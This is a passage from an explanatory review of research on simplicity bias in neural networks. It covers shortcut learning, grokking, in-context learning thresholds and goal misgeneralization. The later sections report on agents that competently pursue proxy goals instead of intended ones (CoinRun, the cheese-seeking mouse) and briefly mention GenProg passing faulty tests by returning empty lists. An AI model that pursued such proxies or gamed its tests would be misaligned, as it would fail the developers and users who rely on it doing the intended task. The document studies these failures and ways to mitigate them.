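Parity also shows that measures of simplicity can disagree. The parity of a whole string has a very short description, but it is as sensitive as a function can be, because flipping any bit changes the answer. Bhattamishra and colleagues tested transformers on the parity of all 40 bits in a string and on the parity of just four of the 40. Describing the second task takes about 17 more bits, to specify which four positions count. Yet transformers learned the second task well and struggled with the first, while LSTMs did the opposite. At least here, transformers favoured the less sensitive function over the one with the shorter description.

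Sterkenburg and colleagues object more generally that a function's description length depends on the language used to describe it, and its number of parameters depends on how one writes it down. The family of curves sin(α*x) has only one adjustable number, α, but it can fit arbitrarily large sets of suitably placed points, however one labels them. Small weights are not obviously the right measure either. In the example of two weights that add up to 2, gradient descent finds (1, 1), but one could just as easily call (2, 0) simpler because it uses only one weight.

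Classical learning theory avoids this problem by measuring the flexibility of the whole class of functions a method can choose from, and its theorems link low flexibility to good generalisation. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no such theorem for the simplicity of an individual function, and they argue that the word "simplicity" obscures this gap. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) adds that the choice of programming language can change the Kolmogorov complexity of any one string by as much as one likes.

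The main reply is that several measures of simplicity give similar answers in small cases. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared Lempel–Ziv complexity with the length of the shortest logical formula for each function and with two measures related to sensitivity. All of them correlated with one another and with how often random networks produced a function, though they differed in which regularities they detected. Paren suggests that the many definitions of simplicity all reflect how much information it takes to describe a function, and so should usually agree except on specially constructed functions. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) connects two of the definitions directly, arguing that keeping a network's weights small already favours functions with short programs.

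This agreement makes it unlikely that the sampling results are an artefact of one formula. But correlations only hold on average, so there can be exceptions like parity. The measures probably differ most on exact rules like those in arithmetic, because changing one digit can change the whole answer.

### What about large language models?

None of these experiments measured how strongly a large language model favours simple functions. The original sampling method works only if the same functions appear repeatedly in the sample. Each extra input bit squares the number of possible functions, so ten bits allow about 10^308 possible functions, and a language model's input can be thousands of words long.

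Researchers would also need a measure of complexity they can apply to such models. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) argues that a useful measure should work across tasks and architectures and be practical for large trained networks. It proposes approximating the learned function with polynomials and treating high-degree terms as a sign of complexity. Scherlis and Belrose offer an efficient way to estimate how much of the weight space around a trained network gives similar behaviour. This could show how much of weight space one solution occupies, but not how much all the alternatives occupy.

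Random networks may be a poor guide to large models. Mingard and colleagues (2025) suggest that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that training adds to the bias already present in random weights.

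## When is the cheapest solution a shortcut, and when is it a general rule?

A network with a bias toward simple functions still has to fit its training data, and the simplest function may fit it badly. The two-part code, a method from information theory, measures both a function's complexity and its errors in bits. Suppose someone has a set of unlabeled photographs, and you want to send them the labels in as short a message as possible. You could first send a model that predicts labels from photographs, then send corrections to its predictions. A simpler model takes fewer bits to send, but if it is less accurate, the corrections take more.

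If the model gives the right label a probability of *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits. That is one bit if the model is just guessing between two labels, and about 0.15 bits if it gives the right one a 90% chance. For *N* examples,

total cost = *L* + *N* × *e*,

where *L* is the number of bits that describe the model and *e* is the average number of excess bits per example, beyond any randomness that no model could predict.

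Suppose a task has yes-or-no labels and three candidate solutions. A table of answers takes 1 bit per example, because it stores every label. A shortcut takes 50 bits to describe, plus 0.2 bits per example. A general rule takes 350 bits to describe, plus 0.05 bits per example.

| Examples | Table of answers | Shortcut | General rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | **20 bits** | 54 bits | 351 bits |
| 500 | 500 bits | **150 bits** | 375 bits |
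| 5,000 | 5,000 bits | 1,050 bits | **600 bits** |

The table takes the fewest bits below about 63 examples, the shortcut from there up to 2,000, and the general rule beyond that. The rule overtakes the shortcut only after so many examples because it is only slightly more accurate. If a model's confidence matches its accuracy, each label takes about 0.2 bits to encode at the shortcut's 97% accuracy and about 0.05 bits at the rule's 99.4%.

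The rule needs fewer total bits than the shortcut once *N* exceeds the difference in the bits needed to describe them divided by the difference in the bits they need per example, which here is 300/0.15, or 2,000 examples. If the shortcut failed more often and needed 0.4 bits per example, the threshold would fall to about 860 examples. But if the shortcut were as accurate as the rule on the training data, it would need fewer total bits however much of that data there was, and the network would need examples on which the shortcut fails.

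Researchers call reliance on such features shortcut learning. For example, a network that sorts photographs of water birds from land birds can do well by using the background, but it then misclassifies a duck on a lawn. Agents trained by reward face a similar trade-off, but it is easier to measure with labelled data.

### Coloured digits

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether networks switch between solutions when the two-part code predicts they will. The networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. The digit's shape was the reliable clue, but each digit was also red or green, and some images had a watermark, a pattern of 32 pixels down the right-hand edge. The images came from two environments with opposite colour codes, so red meant a high digit in one and a low digit in the other.

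To predict the switching points, the researchers estimated *L* for each clue using prequential coding. This method trains a network on a few examples, measures how well it predicts the next batch, adds that batch to the training set, and repeats with a new network. The early networks predict badly, so they need more bits to encode each batch than the final network would. The total of these extra bits is the estimate of *L*. On a graph of prediction error against the number of examples, it is the area between the curve and its final level. A clue therefore has a low *L* if a network can learn it from few examples. To measure each clue separately, the researchers shuffled the others so that they carried no information.

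In the first scenario, the networks could label images by colour, a simple shortcut, or by shape, the reliable clue. Three quarters of the images came from one environment, so colour alone gave the right answer 75% of the time, which left about 0.81 bits to encode per label. Shape always gave the right answer but took more examples to learn. The networks relied on colour when the dataset was small and switched to shape at about the dataset size that the two-part code predicted.

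In the second scenario, the reliable clue was the simpler one. Half of the images came from each environment, so colour alone did not predict the label. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels, so shape predicted only 85% of them correctly, and encoding each label given the shape still took about 0.61 bits. Each environment had its own 50 watermarks. A network that memorised all 100 could tell which environment an image came from, use that to interpret its colour, and get every label right, including the flipped ones. The networks relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes, then on watermarks and colour once they had enough data. The solution based on watermarks and colour would fail in a new environment with unfamiliar watermarks.

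More data can therefore lead the network to abandon a simple shortcut and later to adopt a complex cue that works only in its training environments. Between those two points, simplicity bias keeps the network on the robust rule. In the earlier example, a fourth candidate that needed 4,350 bits plus 0.01 bits per example would need fewer bits than the general rule above 100,000 examples. Marty and colleagues point out that limiting the training data can then be a safeguard, but only if the developer knows roughly where the range that favors the robust rule begins and ends.

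The researchers also varied the clues. Networks stopped using colour sooner when it was less reliable, and took longer to start using the watermarks when there were more to memorise. Across all the settings, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

This is strong evidence about small networks on this kind of task, but it doesn't show that they find the shortest program in any absolute sense. The researchers measured how complex each clue was by training the same kind of network on it, so they showed that how fast a network learns clues separately predicts which one it will use when they appear together. The real networks also switched gradually, using a mixture of clues near the switching point, whereas the theory compared only models that used one set of clues or another. The theory doesn't yet cover photographs and text, which contain many clues that are each partly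 reliable.

### Grokking

Marty and colleagues stopped training soon after a network stopped improving. Networks trained for longer sometimes grok, meaning that long after they have memorised the training examples, they quite suddenly start getting nearly all new ones right.

The standard task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, 70 + 60 is 17. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the network trains on some of them. It can store the answers for those pairs or learn a general method, which in practice represents numbers as angles and adds them.

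Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explained the delay as a competition between two circuits, or parts of the network that each compute answers, one by memorising and the other by generalising. Once both get the training examples right, the loss can fall further only if the network becomes more confident, which usually takes larger weights. But these networks train with weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Training therefore favours the more efficient circuit, which needs smaller weights to produce the same output. If one circuit needs weights with a norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) of 10 and the other needs 8, the penalty for the second is 36% lower.

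A memorising circuit needs larger weights for every example it stores, while a general one handles new examples without any change. So memorising should be more efficient up to some critical dataset size, and the general method more efficient beyond it. This resembles the comparison between the table of answers and the rule, but uses the size of the weights instead of bits.

Efficiency explains which circuit the network ends up using, but generalisation is delayed only if the general circuit is also slower to learn. Varma and colleagues built a simple simulation in which they could set each circuit's efficiency and learning speed. The network generalised without a delay when both circuits were learned at the same speed, and never generalised when the general circuit was less efficient.

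They also measured efficiency in real networks. They trained some networks on random labels, so that these networks could only memorise. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same output, but networks that used the general method did not.

### Running it backwards

The theory predicted that grokking should be reversible. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the pairs until they had learned the general method, then continued training on a small subset. The general method still gave the right answer for every pair in the subset. Yet when the subset was smaller than the critical size, the networks went back to memorising, and their accuracy on the other pairs fell almost to zero, which the researchers called ungrokking. The change was sharp and happened at the same dataset size however strong the weight decay was. This fits the theory, in which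 the strength of weight decay doesn't affect which circuit is more efficient.

Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture of them. Varma and colleagues looked for this in 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs. At least six ended with middling accuracy on new pairs, including one at 83%. Others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully.

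Those long runs are also a reason for caution about published thresholds. *When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) puts the critical data size for modular addition at about 25% of all pairs, in line with some earlier work. But Varma and colleagues saw networks generalise fully from at most 16% of pairs. Singh and colleagues trained for at most 30,000 steps, so their threshold may partly reflect the length of their runs.

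### Is it really about the size of the weights?

Later work supports the idea that a simpler solution replaces a more complex one. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) measured the complexity of trained networks by how far they could be compressed. Complexity rose as the networks memorised and fell as they generalised. Without regularisation (a penalty such as weight decay), complexity stayed high and the networks never generalised.

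*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different measure, the local learning coefficient. This coefficient describes how quickly the volume of almost equally good weight settings around a solution shrinks as the tolerance for extra error tightens. A solution with a lower coefficient has more room around it. If two solutions fit the training data about equally well, Bayesian theory favours the one with the lower coefficient, by an amount proportional to the difference in coefficients times log *n*, where *n* is the number of examples. This advantage grows slowly, only doubling between a thousand examples and a million.

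Researchers disagree more about weight decay. Varma and colleagues acknowledged that networks sometimes grok without it, and suggested that gradient descent itself may have a similar effect. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports results on modular arithmetic at different strengths of weight decay, with ten runs at each.

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average steps until grokking |
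|---|---|---|
| 0.001 or 0.01 | None | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5 | None | – |

But weight decay might matter for some reason other than making the weights small. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025), networks grokked when training penalised other properties, and the usual measure of weight size could rise while they generalised. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) argues that the important factor is the size of each training step relative to the weights. The same step is relatively larger when the weights are smaller.

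In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) rescaled the weights after every training step to keep their total size fixed. The networks grokked at whatever size the researchers chose, so there was no threshold that the weights had to fall below. But larger weights slowed grokking, and keeping them 10% larger roughly doubled the time it took. Over the ranges tested, weight size changed the time about 19-fold and the learning rate changed it only about twofold, which suggests that relative step size isn't the whole explanation. The effect changed in networks with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers and so makes the overall size of the weights matter less. Many transformers use layer normalisation, so weight size may be a poor measure of how simple their solutions are.

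Circuit efficiency also doesn't explain why a network would lose the general solution while training on the same data. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a network on handwritten digits without weight decay for ten million steps, far longer than usual. Its accuracy on new digits peaked at around one million steps and then fell to about 50%, though it still got every training example right. Weight decay made the fall smaller. The theory assumes weight decay, so this result doesn't refute it, but it does show that a network can lose a general solution after finding one.

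### When memorising is slower

A network can also generalise at once because memorising would take it longer. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026), many small transformers generalised without any delay, even though they were well above the size needed to memorise the training set. Song and Ye had expected grokking to start at that size.

The researchers timed memorisation separately, using random labels with the same information content as the real ones. The time depended mainly on the share of the network's capacity that the labels would fill. According to their fitted formula, memorising takes about 37 passes through the data if the labels would fill a tenth of the capacity, and about 3,100 if they would fill half. Larger networks therefore memorise the same data much faster. Consistent grokking began near, but not exactly at, the network size where memorising became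 faster than generalising.

So a network may have room for a table of answers and still not build one. Song and Ye also predicted from their formulas that no network of any size would grok consistently for moduli above about 168. They tested moduli 197 and 199, and none of the network sizes they tried grokked consistently.

Most of this evidence comes from small arithmetic tasks, and *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that attempts to find standard grokking in realistic settings have mostly failed. Varma and colleagues suggest that grokking needs a clear gap between a memorising solution and a general one, whereas language involves many skills that vary widely in efficiency and learning speed. Large models may therefore make many small, unnoticed switches from memorising to general solutions.

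### More examples or more tasks?

Grokking experiments vary how many examples of one task a network sees, while some experiments on in-context learning vary how many tasks it sees. A model learns in context when it works out what to do from examples in its input, without changing its weights.

One such experiment involves urns of coloured balls. Each urn has its own mix of colours. A transformer sees a series of balls drawn from one urn and has to predict the next. It could store the mix in every training urn, work out which urn it is seeing, and predict from the stored mix. Or it could count the colours so far, which works for any urn. With *K* possible colours, the best counting rule gives red a probability of

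(*c* + 1)/(*t* + *K*)

after *t* draws of which *c* were red. With eight colours and four reds in twelve draws, that is 5/20, or 25%.

Storing the mix of each training urn usually gives better predictions on those urns than counting draws does, because a few draws are enough to recognise a familiar urn but not to estimate an unfamiliar mix. However, each new urn adds to what the network has to store, while the counting rule stays the same.

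Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, worked out when each method should appear. They wrote about documents and topics instead of urns, but the mathematics is the same. The stored mixes for *D* urns contain about *D* × *K* numbers, so a network can learn them only after seeing more than about *D* × *K* draws in total. With *K* = 64 colours and series of 128 draws, this takes about 16 series for 32 urns and about 4,096 series for 8,192 urns. The data needed to learn the counting rule doesn't depend on the number of urns. With enough urns, the network should therefore learn to count first and store the mixes later.

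One-layer transformers did this at close to the predicted dataset sizes, although the researchers had not fitted the theory to them. Once the networks began to store the mixes, their predictions for new urns got worse. Adding draws from the same urns pushes the network towards storing the mixes, while adding more urns pushes it towards counting. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that with a fixed set of urns, storing will always replace the general method eventually, unless something limits the size of the network or the length of training.

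They also object to the term "memorising", which most earlier papers use for the stored solution. The network stores the urns, not the particular series it saw. It can therefore predict new draws from those urns, so it has learned something general, though only about the tasks it trained on.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same pattern with urns, linear regression and a classification task, and described it with a relative of the two-part code. They modelled the log odds that a transformer stores its tasks, as opposed to using the general method, as

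γ*N*^(1 − α) × Δ*L* − *C*.

Here *N* is the amount of training, and Δ*L* is how much better the stored solution predicts the training data. *C* is a penalty for its extra complexity, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data that each solution needs. Early in training the penalty dominates, so the network generalises. Later the stored solution's better predictions can outweigh the penalty. After the researchers fitted three constants, including α and γ, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 or higher with how the transformers behaved.

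The delay before the switch to the stored solution grew faster than the number of tasks. Wider networks stored more, as if complexity were penalized less in them. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), an earlier study of linear regression, found the same direction of effect for network size. Its standard transformer needed about 23,000 different regression problems in its training data before more training made it behave more like the general method, while a smaller one needed about 2,900.

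Theory suggests that such thresholds aren't specific to one setup. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) analysed a simplified transformer and found that the transition persisted when the training tasks were related to one another. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) showed that task variety can also speed up learning by shortening the early period in which a network makes little progress.

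### Two thresholds in one network

The difficulty of storing tasks doesn't fully determine the threshold. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which each state depends only on the one before. The network could store the transition probabilities of every training chain, or estimate those of the current chain from the input sequence.

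With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks went on to store the chains and never learned the best general method. Above 94, they learned that method first. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the network's random starting weights, which suggests a race between a circuit that stores chains and one that learns the general method. To test this, the researchers slowed learning in the general circuit without changing what the network could represent, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up storing by giving part of the network the identity of each chain, the threshold rose about tenfold.

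The researchers estimated a second threshold at about 7,000 chains. Between the two thresholds, networks learned the general method but would eventually switch to the stored solution. Above 7,000 chains, networks apparently couldn't store the chains reliably no matter how long they trained, so the general method should last. This estimate is less certain than the lower threshold because it relies on extrapolating how long the general method lasts as the number of chains rises.

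Developers therefore need more variety to make a general method last than to make it appear, and they probably need even more for a larger network.

### Pretraining changes the prices

The description length *L* depends on what the learner has already learned. A network that starts from random weights has to learn what wings and beaks look like before it can use them to classify birds, while one already trained on millions of photographs may only have to learn which features go with which label. Marty and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of varied data, shortens the description of complex solutions in this way.

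In the earlier example, suppose pretraining reduces the general rule from 350 bits to 100 and leaves the shortcut at 50. The rule then needs fewer total bits than the shortcut after about 330 examples instead of 2,000. Pretraining moves this crossover only if it changes the difference between the two lengths, so saving 40 bits on both would leave it at 2,000.

Pretraining can also reduce the number of bits an unreliable solution needs. The complex cue in the example didn't replace the rule until 100,000 examples because it needed 4,350 bits. If pretraining cuts that to 750 and leaves the rule at 350, the cue replaces the rule at 10,000 examples. For instance, a pretrained model that can already recognise which hospital took an X-ray could easily use that to guess the diagnosis.

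Singh and colleagues provide some experimental evidence that earlier learning reduces the data a network needs. They trained a "teacher" network on addition with a modulus of 113 until it grokked, then trained a "student" on addition with a modulus of 107, using only 20% of the pairs. On its own, the student hadn't generalised after 30,000 steps. It generalised quickly when it also learned to match the teacher's output probabilities, even without weight decay and while its weights were growing. The teacher kept supplying information throughout, so this isn't quite pretraining.

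In a closer comparison, they took a network that had already grokked one modulus and continued training it on another. It generalised quickly to the new modulus without a teacher, but soon forgot the old one. The two tasks were nearly identical, so the speedup may not extend to less similar ones. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that transformers that had grokked a task of combining known facts could apply this ability to new facts only to a limited extent.

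## Do trained agents learn simple substitutes for the intended goal?

Agents trained by reward can also learn shortcuts. If the reward is always in the same place during training, an agent can earn it by learning to go to that place and ignoring what is there. When the reward later moves, the agent may flounder, or it may go to the old place, avoiding every obstacle on the way. The second failure is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues the wrong thing. It seems to pursue a proxy goal that coincided with the intended goal during training but no longer does.

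An agent's goal can misgeneralize even when the reward is correct. Such an agent does badly by the same measure that trained it when it faces situations in which the proxy and the intended goal require different actions. By contrast, GenProg, the bug-fixing system that made a sorting program return empty lists, passed its tests because the tests were faulty.

### CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experimental demonstrations. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. The layout changed from level to level, so the agent couldn't memorise a series of moves, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in random places instead, the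 agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Random placement in just 2% of levels made the agents much better at going for the coin, and larger shares helped more. The researchers also worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, since such an agent would sometimes bump into it by accident. Even agents that had only seen the coin at the end missed it a little less often than that, so they hadn't learned to ignore it completely.

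In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could also find coins in the rest of it, where none had appeared in training.

Slightly varying the training environment helped less in a maze experiment. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it kept going to that corner when they moved the cheese. They then trained it with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner, and gradually enlarged the region. The mouse got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

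### Cheese in the corner

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version of the mouse's task to show how an agent's behaviour changes as it learns. The mouse starts in a random cell of an open 11 by 11 grid, moves one cell at a time, and gets a reward of 1 when it reaches the cheese. The cheese is in the top-left corner in a fraction 1 − α of episodes and can be anywhere in the remaining fraction α.

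Later rewards count for less. If the mouse needs *T* moves to reach the cheese, the reward is worth γ^(*T* − 1), where γ is the discount rate. With γ = 0.98, cheese ten moves away is worth about 0.83. A policy's regret is the best possible average return minus the policy's own.

The mouse's policy stayed much the same for long periods and then changed quite suddenly. Early in training, the mouse moved up or left with equal probability in every cell, wherever the cheese was. This always took it to the corner eventually, but it wasted moves bumping into walls. Later it went to the corner without bumping into walls, and passed through the cheese if the cheese lay on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese, wherever the cheese was.

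The corner-seeking policy looks good as long as the cheese is usually in the corner. If mouse and cheese both start in random cells, the cheese is neither below the mouse nor to its right in about 29% of cases. In the other 71%, a mouse that only moves up and left never reaches it.

### Measuring a policy's complexity

Elliott and colleagues measured each policy's complexity by its local learning coefficient, λ, which one of the grokking studies also used. Here the tolerance, ε, is the amount of extra regret allowed. For small ε, the volume of nearby weight settings within that tolerance is roughly proportional to ε^λ, so halving ε divides the volume by about 2^λ, which is 8 if λ is 3 and about 1,000 if λ is 10.

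The average estimates rose with each change of policy, while regret fell.

| Policy | January version (α = 0.68, γ = 0.975) | November revision (α = 0.6, γ = 0.98) |
|---|---|---|
| Drift up and left | 31 | 28 |
| Go to the corner, through the cheese if possible | 107 | 126 |
| Go to the cheese | 562 | 329 |

The estimates are more useful for comparing policies than as exact values. To get them, the researchers let the weights drift randomly near their trained values and measured how much regret rose on average. In the revision, they multiplied this rise by 1,000, so an estimate of 329 means regret rose by about 0.33. That is a large rise for an estimate meant to describe the network's behavior very close to its trained weights.

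Still, the coefficient seems to reflect more than the mouse's performance. Within the two later phases, it often fell slowly while the policy hardly changed. The researchers attribute this to training producing simpler representations of the same policy. The total size of the weights, by contrast, kept growing without any steps.

The researchers also estimated the coefficient using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where the corner-seeking and cheese-seeking policies both have zero regret. In the January version, the estimates still average 103 for one policy and 246 for the other, which suggests that the networks differ internally even where they perform equally well. But the estimates varied widely between runs, and the revision moves them to an appendix with a warning about this.

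### What changes the final policy?

The mouse never learns to look elsewhere for the cheese if it is always in the corner (α = 0). When the cheese is always placed at random (α = 1), nothing favours the corner, so the mouse doesn't learn a policy of heading there. For values of α between 0 and 1, what the mouse learns depends on both α and γ. For the January version, the researchers trained about 25 networks at each of eight settings, with α at 0.47 or 0.68 and γ between 0.9 and 0.99.

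The drifting policy appeared early at every setting, and its estimated complexity stayed about the same. Networks took longer to move on to the corner-seeking policy when γ was high, probably because wasted moves then reduce the reward very little. The revision gives a formula for the number of training steps this takes:

−180 + 688α + 15/(1 − γ).

With α = 0.6, that is about 740 steps for γ = 0.97 and about 1,740 for γ = 0.99. A higher α also delays the change, perhaps because bumping into walls slows only the trips to cheese in the corner, and the mouse then makes fewer of them.

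At the highest discount rate, 0.99, α clearly affected what the networks learned next. With α at 0.68, some went straight from drifting to seeking the cheese. With α at 0.47, some still hadn't learned to seek the cheese when training stopped after five billion moves, even though it had been in a random place in nearly half of all episodes.

### The free-energy formula

Why might a network keep a policy that fails so often? Elliott and colleagues answer this for an idealised Bayesian learner, which keeps a probability for every possible setting of the weights instead of a single setting. After *n* episodes, it multiplies the starting probability of each setting by *e*^(−*nG*), where *G* is that setting's regret. (In practice it has to estimate *G* from the episodes.)

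A policy's total probability depends on its regret and on how many weight settings are nearly as good. After *n* episodes, settings whose regret is more than about 1/*n* higher lose much of their probability, so the relevant volume is the one for a tolerance of 1/*n*, which is proportional to *n*^(−λ). The total is therefore roughly *e*^(−*nG*) × *n*^(−λ). Its negative logarithm is the free energy,

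*F* = *nG* + λ log *n*,

where

- *F* is the free energy, which is lower for more probable policies,
- *n* is the number of episodes,
- *G* is the policy's average regret per episode,
- λ is its local learning coefficient, and
- log is the natural logarithm.

The formula leaves out terms that grow more slowly than log *n*. It resembles the two-part code, except that its complexity penalty grows slowly with the amount of data.

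Now compare a simple policy with a more complex one that has lower regret. Let δ*G* be the simple policy's extra regret and δλ the complex policy's extra complexity. The simple policy's free energy minus the complex policy's is

*n*δ*G* − δλ log *n*.

While this is negative, the simple policy is more probable. The learner switches when it reaches zero, which happens at

*n*/log *n* = δλ/δ*G*.

If δλ is 20 and δ*G* is 0.05, the right-hand side is 400 and the switch happens at about 3,230 episodes. Reducing δ*G* to 0.01 raises the right-hand side to 2,000 and delays the switch to about 19,800 episodes.

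The extra regret depends on how often training episodes test the difference between the two policies. Suppose the simple policy loses 0.5 on average in those episodes and nothing in the others. With δλ still at 20, the switching points are as follows.

| Share of episodes that test the difference | Extra regret δ*G* | Episodes before the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 3,230 |
| 2% | 0.01 | 19,800 |
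| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 527,000 |
| None | 0 | Never |

So the learner is late to pick up a difference that training rarely tests, and it never picks up one that training doesn't test at all. Until the switch, the policy that earns less reward is more probable. Elliott and colleagues argue that a training run of any fixed length could therefore favour a simple policy over the intended one, and they say goal misgeneralization is arguably an example.

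### From the theorem to gradient descent

The theorem applies to a learner that considers every possible setting of the weights. It also assumes that an optimal policy almost always gets the best possible return, which holds if moves have predictable results. Gradient descent instead follows a single path through the weights. It might stay with a poor policy because a better one is more complex, but it might also do so because the slope towards the better one is very slight or because the path doesn't lead there.

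Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out how the two kinds of learning are related. They rely on a hypothesis from earlier work on supervised learning, that each sudden change during training corresponds to a switch the Bayesian learner would also make. If so, the local learning coefficient should rise whenever regret suddenly falls, and it did. This is fairly weak support, because a policy that takes the cheese's position into account would probably be more complex than one that doesn't, whatever caused the change.

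The cheese-seeking policy's estimated complexity is a few hundred higher than the corner-seeking policy's. With α at 0.47 and γ at 0.99, the corner-seeking policy's extra regret should be about 0.3, because it misses the cheese in about a third of episodes. If δλ is 300, a rough calculation with the formula puts the switch near 9,100 episodes. Some networks at that setting hadn't switched after five billion moves, which would be five million episodes even if each one lasted a thousand moves. So *n* in the formula can't simply be the number of training episodes. The formula probably gets the direction of the effects right, but a developer can't use it to work out how long to train.

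### Training where regret is highest

If agents learn proxies because training rarely tests the difference between the proxy and the intended goal, one remedy is to test it more often. But developers may not know what the proxy is. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studied a method that doesn't require them to know. An adversary, another part of the training program, searches for the levels on which the agent has the most regret, and the agent trains on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is highest when the cheese is far from the corner, so it trains on more levels like that.

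The researchers proved two theorems about the difference this makes. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and pursuing the proxy fails only in a share α of training levels. An agent that pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in each of those levels, so its average return is within α of the best possible. If ordinary training stops within ε of the best, and ε is at least α, it could produce this agent. The theorem shows only that this can happen, not which nearly optimal policy training will find, so it needs no assumption about simplicity.

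Minimax regret training instead aims for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. In principle, one policy could be optimal on every level, so the smallest possible worst case is zero. An agent whose worst-case regret is at most ε also has a regret of at most ε on any mix of levels. For example, an agent with an average regret of 0.05 could still fail completely on 1% of levels, which a worst-case regret of 0.05 would rule out.

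In practice, the adversary has to find the right levels and estimate regret on them. The researchers tried one adversary that stored and reused high-regret levels, and another that also randomly edited them. To estimate regret, they compared the agent's current score with either its best score so far on that level or the true maximum, which they calculated by solving the level. They tested three tasks and varied the share of levels that separated the proxy from the intended goal, between 0.001% and 10%.

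Under ordinary training, the mouse learned to seek cheese that was usually in a corner only when about 10% of levels separated the goals. At 1%, the mouse still misgeneralized under ordinary training, but every version of the regret-based method succeeded. When the editing adversary had the true maximum scores, it did well on all three tasks at every share above zero, even one level in 100,000.

The other versions were less reliable. In one task, the mouse had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Levels with many keys and few chests distinguished the goal of opening chests from that of collecting keys, but the agent seldom got a high score on them by chance. Its best score so far was therefore a poor estimate of the highest possible score, so the adversary underestimated the agent's regret. The editing adversary did worse than ordinary training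 in this task.

The adversary can find a level that separates the goals only if the training levels include one or its edits can create one. The method also needs a reward that stays correct on unusual levels, where a developer is most likely to have specified it badly.

### Is simplicity the reason?

Regret-based training could work regardless of why agents learn the proxy. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, either because the proxies rely on simpler features or because they yield reward more often. Their experiments did not separate these causes.

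Frequent payoffs seem to explain the agent's behaviour in the researchers' own version of the keys task better than simplicity does. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so almost every key led to a reward. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although it could use only half the keys. "Collect keys" is hardly a simpler goal to state than "open chests", but the agent usually ran short of keys in training, and picking one up is an earlier step towards a reward.

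An agent may also find one feature easier to perceive than another. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, then let them choose between pairs of objects. Shape usually influenced their choices more than colour did, and crosses were the most influential feature and black the least. "Yellow" and "diagonal line" are both short descriptions, and which one an agent follows probably depends more on the images and the details of the network than on any general ranking of simplicity.

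What agents learn first also affects what they value later. Brown and Young trained most of their agents on one object and then on another. After the second stage, these agents still valued features of the first object, even features the second object lacked. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents also learned less about the second object's new features.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value to the agent is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises those values until the object is worth enough for the agent to pursue it reliably. Suppose the object must be worth 1 for this to happen, and all features are equally noticeable. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" 0.5 each. A black cross is then already worth 0.5, so training on black crosses adds only 0.25 each to "black" and "cross". The agent ends up valuing red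 at 0.5 and black at 0.25, although its latest training was on black. Reversing the order of training makes it value black more than red.

The goals are equally simple in either order, so simplicity alone can't explain such a difference. But order seems to have had a fairly small effect overall, since a version of the model that ignored it predicted the agents' choices almost as well. Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one random seed.

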